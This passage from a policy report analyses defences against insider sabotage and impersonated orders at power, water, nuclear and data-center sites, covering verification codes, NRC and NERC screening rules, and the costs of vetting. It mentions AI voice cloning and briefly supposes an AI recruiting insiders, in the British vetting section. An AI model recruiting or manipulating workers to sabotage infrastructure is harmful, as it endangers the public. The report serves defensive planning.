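The FBI still advises people to look for distorted hands and odd shadows, and to listen for delays in voice calls. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) lists a flat tone and choppy sentences as further signs. But the FBI concedes that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. These clues will become less useful as the technology improves, so a plant is safer with checks that work even when the imitation is perfect.

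The simplest check is a call-back, in which the operator hangs up and telephones the supposed sender on a number the plant already has. In the $129 million case, the impostors generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so an employee who searched for the name would have been reassured. Calling the firm's switchboard would probably have exposed the fraud.

A second channel helps only if the person receiving the order chooses it. At Fideuram, the same fraudsters were behind the WhatsApp request and the telephone call that confirmed it, though the two may have looked like independent sources.

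An ordinary workplace can verify orders with pre-shared codes, as missile crews do. IT Pro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* describes how a Ferrari executive stopped an impostor in 2024 by asking a personal question. The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word. A plant would do better with a list of single-use codes, since anyone who overhears a permanent password can repeat it.

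The codes also need to be long enough to resist an adversary that can call many sites. With a four-digit code, one guess at each of 1,000 sites would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999^1000). With six digits, the chance would be about 0.1 percent. A wrong code should prompt a warning to other sites. Staff need a firm rule against reading a code to any caller who asks for it, because some of the people who impersonated US officials gained access to their targets' contact lists by asking for an authentication code.

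A mandatory delay gives people time to make these checks and gives a doubtful colleague time to speak. It matters more at a plant than at a bank because stolen money can sometimes be recovered. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in its transfers, and authorities in three countries helped it recover roughly €53 million. Plant operators can't take back sewage released into a river or undo the damage to a seized turbine, so they have to wait before carrying out the order.

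All these checks depend on whether staff feel able to use them on a superior. The nurses in Hofling's study had a rule that entitled them to refuse, but they expected trouble if they did. Brinsa argues that a company should back an employee who delays a payment to check it, even if the caller turns out to be the real boss. Managers could make checking easier by giving the code without being asked and thanking people who call them back.

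A plant can also build the check into its equipment, much as a permissive action link is built into a nuclear weapon. If a dangerous command needs a code that only a separate office can issue, a deceived operator cannot carry it out just by following orders.

### What control rooms require

Public rules for North American grid operators deal more with misheard instructions than with forged ones. Under a standard called COM-002-4, the person who receives a spoken operating instruction normally repeats it back, and the person who gave it confirms that the repetition is correct. This prevents operators from opening the wrong switch because they misheard an instruction. It does little against an impostor, who can also confirm the repetition. Another standard, CIP-012, requires utilities to protect certain operating data sent between control centers, but it lets them exclude spoken communication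 from their plans.

Grid operators have a protection that Hering lacked. They must normally obey their regional reliability coordinator, but they may refuse an instruction that would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. This gives a careful operator grounds to reject a harmful order without first proving it false.

Federal law requires American water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency response plan, but it does not specify how an operator should verify a telephoned order. Individual utilities may specify this in procedures they do not publish. Some control rooms have dedicated telephone lines to one another, and many operators know their regular callers, though a familiar voice is now much weaker evidence of who is calling than it was.

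### When waiting does harm

Checking an order does little harm when the work is planned a week ahead, but in an emergency, a delay of a few minutes can let a local fault become a regional blackout. If *D* is the harm from delaying a real order to check it and *H* is the harm from obeying a forged one, a check that always catches forgeries is worthwhile when the forged share of orders is greater than *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*).

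Suppose that obeying a forged order would cost $50 million. On an ordinary day, a five-minute call-back might cost $100, so it would be worthwhile if at least one order in 500,000 were forged. During an emergency, the same delay might cost $100,000, and the call-back would be worthwhile only if at least about one order in 500 were forged. But an adversary would prefer to strike when operators are busy and have an excuse to skip the check, so the share of orders that are forged could be highest when checking costs the most.

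One answer is to let operators make equipment safe immediately and require checks only for riskier actions. This works for an overheating machine but is less useful on the grid, where cutting power to a district can save the rest of the network but can also be the damage an attacker wants.

Codes are better suited to emergencies than call-backs because people do most of the preparation in advance. Comparing two short codes takes seconds, while a call-back may take minutes and fails if the manager does not answer. Operators can also check an order against their own instruments. If a caller orders them to disconnect a line because it is overloaded, the readings should show the overload, unless an attacker has tampered with those too. This check tests the reason for the order as well as its source, so it can catch a mistaken order from a real manager who has been deceived.

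A site also has to decide in advance what operators should do if the code list is missing or the telephone network is down. They might act on a familiar voice alone if the step is easy to reverse, but require confirmation from a second site for anything that could destroy equipment. If the rule lets them skip the check in any emergency, a forger can avoid it by claiming there is one.

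## Screening rules at civilian nuclear plants and electric utilities

Public rules already require some civilian operators to use practices similar to those of the nuclear forces. An American nuclear power plant must screen and monitor nearly everyone who works there without an escort. A large grid control center must check its staff's identities and criminal records, but no general federal rule requires a water utility to screen its staff.

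### Getting into a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each nuclear power plant to have a fenced protected area, which contains vital areas such as the control room and the spent fuel pool. eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* lists what a company must check before it grants anyone unescorted access to either kind of area. The same checks apply to people who could affect the plant's safety or security by computer, including remotely.

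The company confirms the applicant's identity with a Social Security number and fingerprints, and reviews their criminal record and full credit history. It contacts every employer from the past year and the main employer in each month of the two years before that. It also asks references about the applicant's character. These references cannot be close relatives or live with the applicant.

Every applicant takes a standardized psychological test, which the PRP does not routinely require. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores cause concern and everyone in a critical job, such as a reactor operator or armed guard. The test screens for signs of mental disturbance, so it is better suited to finding a mentally ill insider than one who might take a bribe.

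Plants also share their access decisions. If one plant has denied someone access, another cannot let that person in, even with an escort, without repeating the whole initial process. This makes it harder to pass a problem employee along, as the Army did with Nidal Hasan. But a worker who left on good terms and returns within 30 days only has to give consent, disclose their personal history and prove their identity again.

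### Watching people afterward

Everyone with unescorted access must take training in behavioral observation, pass an examination and take a refresher course about once a year. They must report questionable behavior by others, as PRP members must. An earlier version of this duty applied to Sharif Mobley's coworkers, who apparently reported nothing. If a report gives the company's reviewing official reason to doubt someone's reliability, the official must withdraw or end that person's access during the investigation. Workers must also promptly report their own arrests, which the official must assess the same day.

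Supervisors review each worker every year. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three years for operators, guards and the administrators of plant computers. People in those three jobs also have a new psychological assessment every five years.

A credit check this infrequent would rarely expose a bribe in time. If a worker's finances change at a random point in a three-year cycle, the next check is 18 months away on average. Like the government's credit checks, these checks are also better at finding debts than bribes.

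### Drugs, alcohol and tiredness

The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules (Part 26) require drug and alcohol tests before a worker gets access and at random afterward. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of workers, and someone who has just taken a test can be chosen again. At that minimum rate, if the draws are independent and spread over the year, about 61 percent (*e*^−0.5) of workers will go a year without a random test, and about 22 percent will go three years without one.

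Plants must send their results to the NRC every year, but recent industry-wide totals are hard to find.

 Slides published by the federal drug abuse agency SAMHSA (2019) give draft figures for 2018:

| | 2018 (draft) |
|---|---|
| People tested | 145,798 |
| Positive results or refusals | 1,185 (0.81%) |
| Rate among plant employees | 0.28% |
| Rate among contractors | 1.06% |
| Share of violations found before access | 69.8% |
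| Share of violations found by random tests | 17.7% |

Most of these people were never allowed into a plant, and random tests caught about 210. Like the PRP's removal figures, the totals leave out anyone who beat the test. Between 25 and 30 percent of each year's drug testing violations are attempts to cheat, according to NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Most people who try to cheat bring a substitute such as synthetic urine, which they can do because workers usually give the sample in private.

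Part 26 also limits working hours for operators, guards and some maintenance staff. They normally cannot work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period or more than 72 hours in any seven-day period. These limits support two-person control because a tired partner is more likely to miss a mistake or an improper act.

### Two people, but only after a threat

Under eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a company must impose a two-person rule in a nuclear plant's vital areas only in response to a credible threat to the site or other credible information. The two people must stay in each other's sight, but unlike the Air Force's rule for no-lone zones, this rule does not require each to understand the other's work.

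This arrangement depends on somebody reporting the recruiter. Suppose three operators refuse an approach before a fourth accepts, and each refusal has a 20 percent chance of being reported, as in the earlier example. The chance of at least one report by then is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 percent. In the other 51 percent of cases, the fourth operator could still enter a vital area alone. It is also unclear whether an approach at one plant would count as credible information at another.

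The plant's alarm system is always under two-person control. Staff watch the site from two alarm stations. An operator in one cannot switch off a detector or unlock a protected door unless the operator in the other agrees, so a gang that seized one station would still need the other.

The NRC considers collusion and coercion more directly where companies hold special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. A rule reproduced by FindLaw requires some of these companies to identify every job whose holder could steal material or commit dangerous sabotage, whether alone, with help from someone who lacks the relevant federal clearance, or by coercing another person. Other industries could draw up a similar list.

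### What the NRC is changing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, partly to reduce the burden of its security rules. In June 2026 the commission proposed the following changes, among many others:

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | At entry, then every 3 or 5 years | At entry only |
| Criminal history | Every 3 or 5 years | Every 5 years, or 10 if the plant joins a federal monitoring program |
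| Supervisor's annual review | Everyone | Only workers whose supervisor sees them too seldom to judge them |
| Random drug and alcohol tests | 50% a year | 25% for most plant employees, 50% for contractors and critical jobs |
| Saliva drug tests | Only when staff must watch the collection | Allowed for every drug test |
| Two people in vital areas | After a credible threat | No change |

Ending the credit recheck would remove the only required financial check after a worker gets access. The NRC argues that rechecks add little, because criminal records and behavioral observation reveal problems more effectively. The NRC is right that a check every few years is a slow way to find a bribe, but debt does not appear in a criminal record, and a worker can hide it from colleagues.

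The monitoring program is better than the periodic criminal checks it would replace, because the FBI's Rap Back service, described earlier, could notify a plant of an arrest years before the next scheduled check. Saliva tests would also make cheating harder because staff watch the worker give the sample. But halving the random testing rate would raise the share of affected employees who go a year without a test from about 61 to 78 percent. The NRC justifies the lower rate with about 35 years of data showing that plant employees test positive much less often than contractors.

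Some smaller changes would weaken the role of a second person. Today, vehicle searches at checkpoints in the outer part of the site require two security workers, one of whom must be armed and watch the search. Anyone escorting a visitor who is doing work must also have general knowledge of that work. The proposed text drops both requirements, though companies could keep these practices voluntarily.

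Existing plants have to follow the current requirements until these changes take effect. The tracker in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, gives an expected date of January 12, 2027, for the final rule.

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, its final rules for licensing new kinds of reactors. The rules let some future plants use a lighter screening program, with no psychological assessment and much less training in behavioral observation. To qualify, a plant must show that an attacker could not cause a large release of radiation even if no guard or operator intervened. This is a reasonable way to decide how much screening a reactor needs for public safety, but it does not address the cost of an outage like the one at Doel.

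*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that the NRC will also cut its baseline security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The commission is retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorization and fitness for duty. It says it can still oversee these programs effectively, but inspectors will have less time to find out whether workers report one another.

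### The electric grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory standards, and federal regulators approve them for the United States. Its standard CIP-004 requires a personnel risk assessment before someone gets electronic or unescorted physical access to the more important computer systems that run the grid. The utility must confirm the person's identity, check seven years of criminal history everywhere they lived for six months or more, and repeat the assessment at least every seven years.

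CIP-004 does not list crimes that disqualify an applicant, so each utility sets its own criteria. It also does not require credit checks, psychological assessments, drug testing or behavioral observation. A utility may do more, but an operator with no criminal record could meet the standard while deeply in debt.

The standard is stronger on access. Staff must be trained before they get access and at least every 15 months afterward. When someone leaves, the utility must remove their physical and remote access within 24 hours. A similar rule for water utilities might have stopped the former employee in Kansas.

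CIP-004 covers employees and contractors according to the computer systems they can access. NERC sorts these systems into high, medium and low impact, and the risk assessment applies to people with access to high-impact systems or to medium-impact systems with certain outside network connections. Large control centers are usually covered. A power station generally reaches the medium category only if its shared control systems could affect at least 1,500 megawatts. The assessment therefore leaves out staff at many smaller stations and most people who work only on local distribution lines.

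The 1,500-megawatt threshold makes more sense against one bad insider at one site than against an adversary that can approach many sites at once, because five 300-megawatt stations produce as much power as one station at the threshold. The focus on computers leaves another gap, since a mechanic who can drain a turbine's oil by hand, as somebody did at Doel, may not need access to any system that CIP-004 protects.

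### Water and chemical plants

The federal law that requires larger water utilities to assess their risks, including deliberate attacks, does not require background checks. States license treatment plant operators, mainly to make sure they are competent. Some utilities screen their staff anyway, and state or local rules may require it.

A federal program for high-risk chemical plants went further, requiring checks of identity, criminal history, the right to work and possible terrorist ties for people with access to sensitive areas. Public water systems were exempt, even though many store chlorine. The program's legal authority lapsed in July 2023.

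### Britain and the international guidance

In Britain the government, not the plant, vets people for sensitive civil nuclear jobs. The lower levels of national clearance include a search of criminal and security service records. A higher level adds a credit check, and the highest adds a detailed interview and a full review of the person's finances. The security service may know that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, which an American utility would be unlikely to discover. Its records would help much less if the recruiter were an AI that had never contacted anyone before.

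British regulators set the security outcomes a nuclear site must achieve and approve its plan for achieving them. The site therefore has some freedom to decide where to require two people. The NRC's proposal would move American plants toward this approach.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nonbinding guidance on insiders, which it revised in 2020. The guidance recommends combining trustworthiness checks with limits on each person's access, and it covers insiders whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge. In separate recommendations on physical protection, the agency calls for constant surveillance, for example under a two-person rule, whenever people are in an area that holds the most sensitive nuclear material. Unlike the NRC's rule for vital areas, this recommendation applies whether or not there is a threat, though it is meant mainly for material that could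 be made into a bomb.

### The programs side by side

The table shows the minimum that each set of national rules requires.

| | PRP | US nuclear plants | US grid (CIP-004) | US water utilities | British nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People with nuclear weapons duties | Anyone with unescorted access, and some remote staff | People with access to more important grid computers | No general federal screening | Staff and contractors, at levels set by their access |
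| Psychological check | Medical records review; no routine test | Test for all; interview for critical jobs | None | None | No routine test in vetting |
| Financial check | Yes, through the clearance | Credit history at entry and every 3 or 5 years | None | None | At higher clearance levels |
| Drug testing | Yes | Before access and at random | None | No general federal rule | Not part of vetting |
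| Continuous observation | Yes, with a duty to report | Yes, with a duty to report | None | None | Managers and staff report concerns |
| Two-person control | Always, around weapons | Vital areas after a threat; alarm changes always | None | None | Depends on the site's approved plan |

These checks work best against bribery, because screeners at a nuclear plant or a British clearance officer may notice heavy debts. Screening under CIP-004 would catch only applicants with a relevant criminal record, and an employee who takes a first bribe usually has none.

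Records rarely reveal coercion, so colleagues usually have to notice it. Nuclear plants require workers to report their concerns about colleagues, but no federal screening rule requires grid or water workers to do so.

Background checks do little against deception, so training is more useful. CIP-004 requires utilities to remind staff about security every three months, and a utility could use those reminders to warn them about cloned voices and friendly strangers.

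## Could screening be extended to whole infrastructure workforces?

No public count exists of the people at American power, water and data center sites who could cause or prevent serious harm. An estimate has to start from total employment and rely on assumptions about which jobs matter most.

### How many people

About 420,600 people worked in electricity generation, transmission and distribution in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Utilities*. The bureau reports that private generating companies alone employed 161,100 that December. The US Water Alliance's *Water Workforce and Leadership Library* (2025) puts the water utility workforce at 300,000.

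Counts of U.S. data center workers differ by a factor of 20. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent jobs in data centers in 2024. It scaled up an estimate of 7,600 for Virginia, which has about a third of the country's data center capacity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computing Infrastructure Providers* gives 466,100 for May 2026. That category also covers data processing and web hosting, so it includes many people who never enter a data center, and Virginia has only 4 percent of its jobs despite having so much of the capacity. Food & Water Watch wants a moratorium on new data centers and has a reason to prefer a low number, but its figure is probably closer to the actual number of data center workers. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* notes that large projects often promise only dozens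 to a few hundred permanent workers.

Critical operators are a much smaller group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* counts 43,700 people in those jobs, including 5,200 reactor operators and 8,600 distributors and dispatchers, who direct power across the grid. The Bureau's *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators* counts another 132,400 workers.

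The high estimate below treats all of these operators as critical, along with all 23,000 data center workers. The low estimate includes every reactor operator, distributor and dispatcher, but assumes that only one in five other power plant operators, one in ten water operators and one in ten data center workers are critical. Mechanics, engineers and network administrators can also do great damage, so both estimates assume that one of them is critical for every four power or water operators.

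| | All staff, low | All staff, high | Critical, low | Critical, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 420,600 | 420,600 | 24,700 | 54,600 |
| Water | 300,000 | 300,000 | 16,600 | 165,500 |
| Data centers | 23,000 | 466,100 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| Total | 743,600 | 1,186,700 | 43,600 | 243,100 |

For comparison, the military's two nuclear reliability programs covered 47,067 people at the end of 2016, according to GAO. The low estimate of critical operators is slightly smaller, and the high estimate for all staff is about 25 times as large.

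### What screening would cost

DCSA (2025) lists the prices it charges federal agencies. From October 2026, its simplest background investigation costs $197, and the one for a Top Secret clearance costs $5,890 for agencies outside the Defense Department. Continuous vetting costs $83.40 per person a year. Prices for drug tests and psychological assessments vary by provider, so the figures used for them below are assumptions. The cost of running the program is also an assumption.

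| Yearly cost per person | Basic screening | Full screening |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation, spread over five years | $39 | $1,178 |
| Continuous vetting | $83 | $83 |
| Drug test at $60, every other year or every year | $30 | $60 |
| Yearly psychological assessment | None | $500 |
| One $120,000 administrator per 1,000 or per 200 staff | $120 | $600 |
| Total, rounded | $270 | $2,420 |

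Full screening resembles the screening in the nuclear weapons programs. The yearly totals are these costs multiplied by the workforce estimates. The last column applies the PRP's 1990 removal rate of 2.9 percent.

| | Basic screening | Full screening | Removals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, low | $200 million | $1.8 billion | 21,600 |
| All staff, high | $320 million | $2.9 billion | 34,400 |
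| Critical operators, low | $12 million | $106 million | 1,300 |
| Critical operators, high | $66 million | $588 million | 7,000 |

Full screening would cost about 2 percent of a typical power plant operator's pay and 4 percent of a water operator's. It would be cheapest, relative to what it protects, at data centers. Food & Water Watch notes that Anthropic announced a $50 billion data center investment with 800 permanent jobs. Fully screening those workers would cost about $1.9 million a year.

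Legal access to records and investigators' capacity would also limit screening. Private employers cannot search the government's terrorism and financial crime records, so Congress would probably have to give utilities access to federal vetting. At the rate of alerts reported for late 2025, screening 743,600 more people would generate about 8,400 more alerts a quarter. Investigators already had 27,000 alerts pending in June 2026.

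A second person on every shift would cost far more than screening. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees if each works 1,800 hours a year. A second power plant operator at all hours would cost about $736,000 a year, based on the 2025 median pay of $105,080 plus an assumed 40 percent for benefits. At a water plant, where median pay was $60,020, the cost would be about $420,000. Giving every power and water operator a partner would cost $17.6 billion a year. Even if only one in ten needed a new partner, the cost would be $1.8 billion, as much as the low estimate for fully screening everyone.

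### Losing people who are hard to replace

If screening removed 2.9 percent of operators a year, it would remove about 1,270 in power and 3,840 in water. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 3,400 openings a year for power operators and 10,700 for water operators, so removals could increase the number of operators these industries need to hire by more than a third.

New power plant operators and dispatchers also typically need several years to become fully competent. If training takes three years, replacing 2.9 percent of operators annually would leave people still learning the job in about 8.7 percent of posts (2.9 × 3). Reactor operators are even harder to replace, because their licenses do not transfer between plants. A less experienced partner is less likely to notice an improper act, so removing operators could weaken two-person control.

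Water utilities would have the most trouble replacing workers removed by screening. EPA's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) says that about a third of the water workforce is near retirement age and that few people are available to replace them. Goethals (2026), in *Building a Resilient Water Workforce in U.S. Cities*, cites a warning that the industry could lose more than 27,500 operators by 2031. Five years of removals at the PRP rate would add about 19,200 to that loss. Goethals works for Veolia, which runs water plants and offers operator training, and so benefits from attention to the shortage. Federal forecasters expect automation to reduce the number of water operator jobs by 7 percent by 2034, but plants will still have to replace most of the operators who retire.

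The 2.9 percent rate may be too high for utilities. It comes from a young military workforce in which drug use was a leading cause of removal. Only 0.28 percent of nuclear plant employees failed or refused a drug test in 2018. But the first round of checks could remove more people than later rounds, because many utility workers have never faced such screening. In the Army trial of automated checks described earlier, about 3 percent of clearance holders had serious issues.

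The armed forces can move a decertified technician to another job, but a small waterworks may have no other job to offer and nobody else licensed to run the plant. Its manager would then have a strong reason to overlook warning signs, as the Army did with Nidal Hasan when psychiatrists were scarce.

### Privacy, law and discrimination

Workers could reasonably object that the government would be collecting their medical and financial secrets to prevent something almost none of them will ever do. The records would also help a recruiter find workers to bribe or coerce. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people from its background investigation system. A similar file on utility workers could show who is in debt, who has been ill and whose relatives live abroad. The government could reduce this danger by storing only the final decision and deleting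 the evidence after any appeal, but continuous vetting would still require it to keep at least a list of whom to watch.

American law allows much of this screening if the job justifies it. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld drug tests without individual suspicion for railway workers involved in accidents and for customs officers seeking certain sensitive posts. In 1997 it struck down a Georgia law that required political candidates to take drug tests, because the state had shown no real danger to justify the searches. These rulings matter for water utilities because local governments employ 74 percent of water operators, and the Constitution limits how governments search their employees. A court would be more likely to accept tests for an operator who controls chlorine dosing than for a billing clerk.

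Private employers face other limits. They need a worker's written permission to obtain a credit report, and some states restrict credit checks in hiring. Federal disability law allows medical examinations of current employees only if they are related to the job and necessary to the business. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that a common personality test counted as a medical examination because it could reveal mental illness. Unions at private companies can usually insist on bargaining over drug tests for current staff. Congress could override some of these limits for critical operators, but doing so for more than a million people would be harder to justify.

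Screening can also exclude some groups more than others. A criminal record check will exclude more applicants from groups that the police arrest more often, and suspicion of foreign ties falls mainly on immigrants. Civil rights law allows workers to challenge a rule that has this effect, and the employer must then show that the rule is job-related and necessary. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal the law. A short list of relevant crimes, time limits on old convictions and a right to appeal would make the checks fairer and keep utilities from losing good operators over offenses that have little to do with sabotage.

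### Hidden illness, contractors and resentment

People who could lose their jobs over an illness may avoid doctors. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 American pilots led by the physician William Hoffman, 56 percent said they had avoided health care or withheld health information for fear of losing their medical certificate. The survey relied on volunteers, who may have had more reason to worry than other pilots. Even a much lower rate would mean that strict medical screening leads some people to hide illness. Paid leave and a clear way back to the post would help, and the nuclear programs already treat suspension as temporary. A utility with three employees would need outside help to offer paid leave or a way back.

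Contractors are harder to screen than permanent staff because they move between sites. Some equipment suppliers also employ technicians abroad who connect to a plant's controls remotely, and American records contain little about people who have always lived elsewhere. The plant can control the connection instead, by having an employee on site open it for a set time, watch the work and close it afterward. That employee would serve as the second person under a two-person rule.

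Emergencies create a similar problem. After a hurricane, crews from other states restore the power, and a utility cannot wait months for their background checks. Abrams found that the military had accepted this limit too, describing the PRP in its rules as a peacetime program that might be impractical in war. Unscreened people might therefore handle nuclear weapons in a crisis. Visiting crews could work alongside local staff, who would operate the most dangerous controls.

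Screening might also lead loyal workers to attack in revenge for being removed. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people in a workforce of 100,000 would accept a bribe and that screening finds three of them. If it removes 2,900 people in total and one in 1,000 of those wants revenge, it creates about three new attackers, as many as it found. The way an employer removes people therefore matters. Someone who has lost access is less dangerous than a current employee, provided the utility cancels remote logins the same day, which the Kansas water district failed to do. An explanation, an appeal and help finding other work would give people less reason to seek revenge.

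### What happened at ports and airports

The United States has already screened large civilian workforces. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Transportation Worker Identification Credential, a card for people who need unescorted access to secure areas of ports and ships. More than two million people have enrolled. The card lasts five years and has cost about $125. The government checks applicants against terrorism, criminal and immigration records. Some serious crimes disqualify an applicant permanently and others for a period of years, but applicants can appeal or request a waiver.

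The program shows that the government can check millions of people cheaply, but auditors found serious weaknesses in it. In 2011 GAO reported that its investigators had entered ports by showing counterfeit cards or genuine cards obtained by fraud, and by giving false reasons for their visits. GAO added that the Department of Homeland Security had never assessed whether the program improved security. In 2016 the department's inspector general found that weak oversight and poor quality control still made the background checks less reliable than they should have been.

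Airport workers go through similar checks. In 2015 the inspector general compared about 900,000 of them with a fuller set of terrorism records and found 73 with terrorism-related codes whom the Transportation Security Administration had missed, though such a code does not prove that someone is a terrorist. The rules had not given the agency access to all the relevant records, and a utility program would depend on the same kind of access.

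Neither credential is designed to detect changes in a holder's intentions or state of mind. In August 2018 Richard Russell, a ground worker who had passed the background check at Seattle-Tacoma airport, stole an empty airliner that could be operated without a key or a second person. He flew it for about an hour and died when he crashed it.

These programs are a fair guide to basic screening but offer little evidence about full screening, because they include no psychological assessment or duty to watch colleagues. Basic screening would cost roughly ten times as much per year as the port card, mostly because it adds continuous vetting, drug tests and administrators.

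### Making fewer posts dangerous

The alternative is to redesign the work so that fewer people can do great harm, and to screen those few well. The nuclear programs already do this by limiting the number of posts that need certification.

Many of the changes are ordinary engineering. A water plant can feed a treatment chemical from a tank that holds only about a day's supply, which limits how much anyone can add at once. A mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening too far, and a second lock can protect a drain that staff seldom use. These controls work the same way whether the operator was bribed, coerced, manipulated or made an honest mistake.

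Redesign also makes two-person control affordable. If only two hour-long tasks a week can cause serious damage, a power plant needs a second operator for 104 hours a year, which costs about $8,500 instead of $736,000. Fully screening only critical operators would save $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a year compared with the low estimate for all staff. At $100,000 a site, the savings would pay for changes at 12,000 to 17,000 sites a year.

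This approach would leave a recruiter with fewer people to identify, and the recruiter could concentrate on them. The engineers who maintain the safeguards, including those who work for a supplier, would also become critical operators. Staff would still need a way around an automatic control when it fails, since water operators must be able to run equipment by hand during a power cut. A plant could require two people to use that override and record every use.

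Very small utilities would need outside help. According to the US Water Alliance, 85 percent of water utilities have three or fewer employees, too few to staff even one post around the clock. But more than 80 percent of drinking water utilities serve fewer than 500 people, so an attack on one would harm far fewer people than an attack on a city's supply. Neighboring utilities could share an approver for dangerous tasks, who would confirm each one by telephone or over a secure connection. Because that person could affect many towns at once, they should be among the first to receive full screening.
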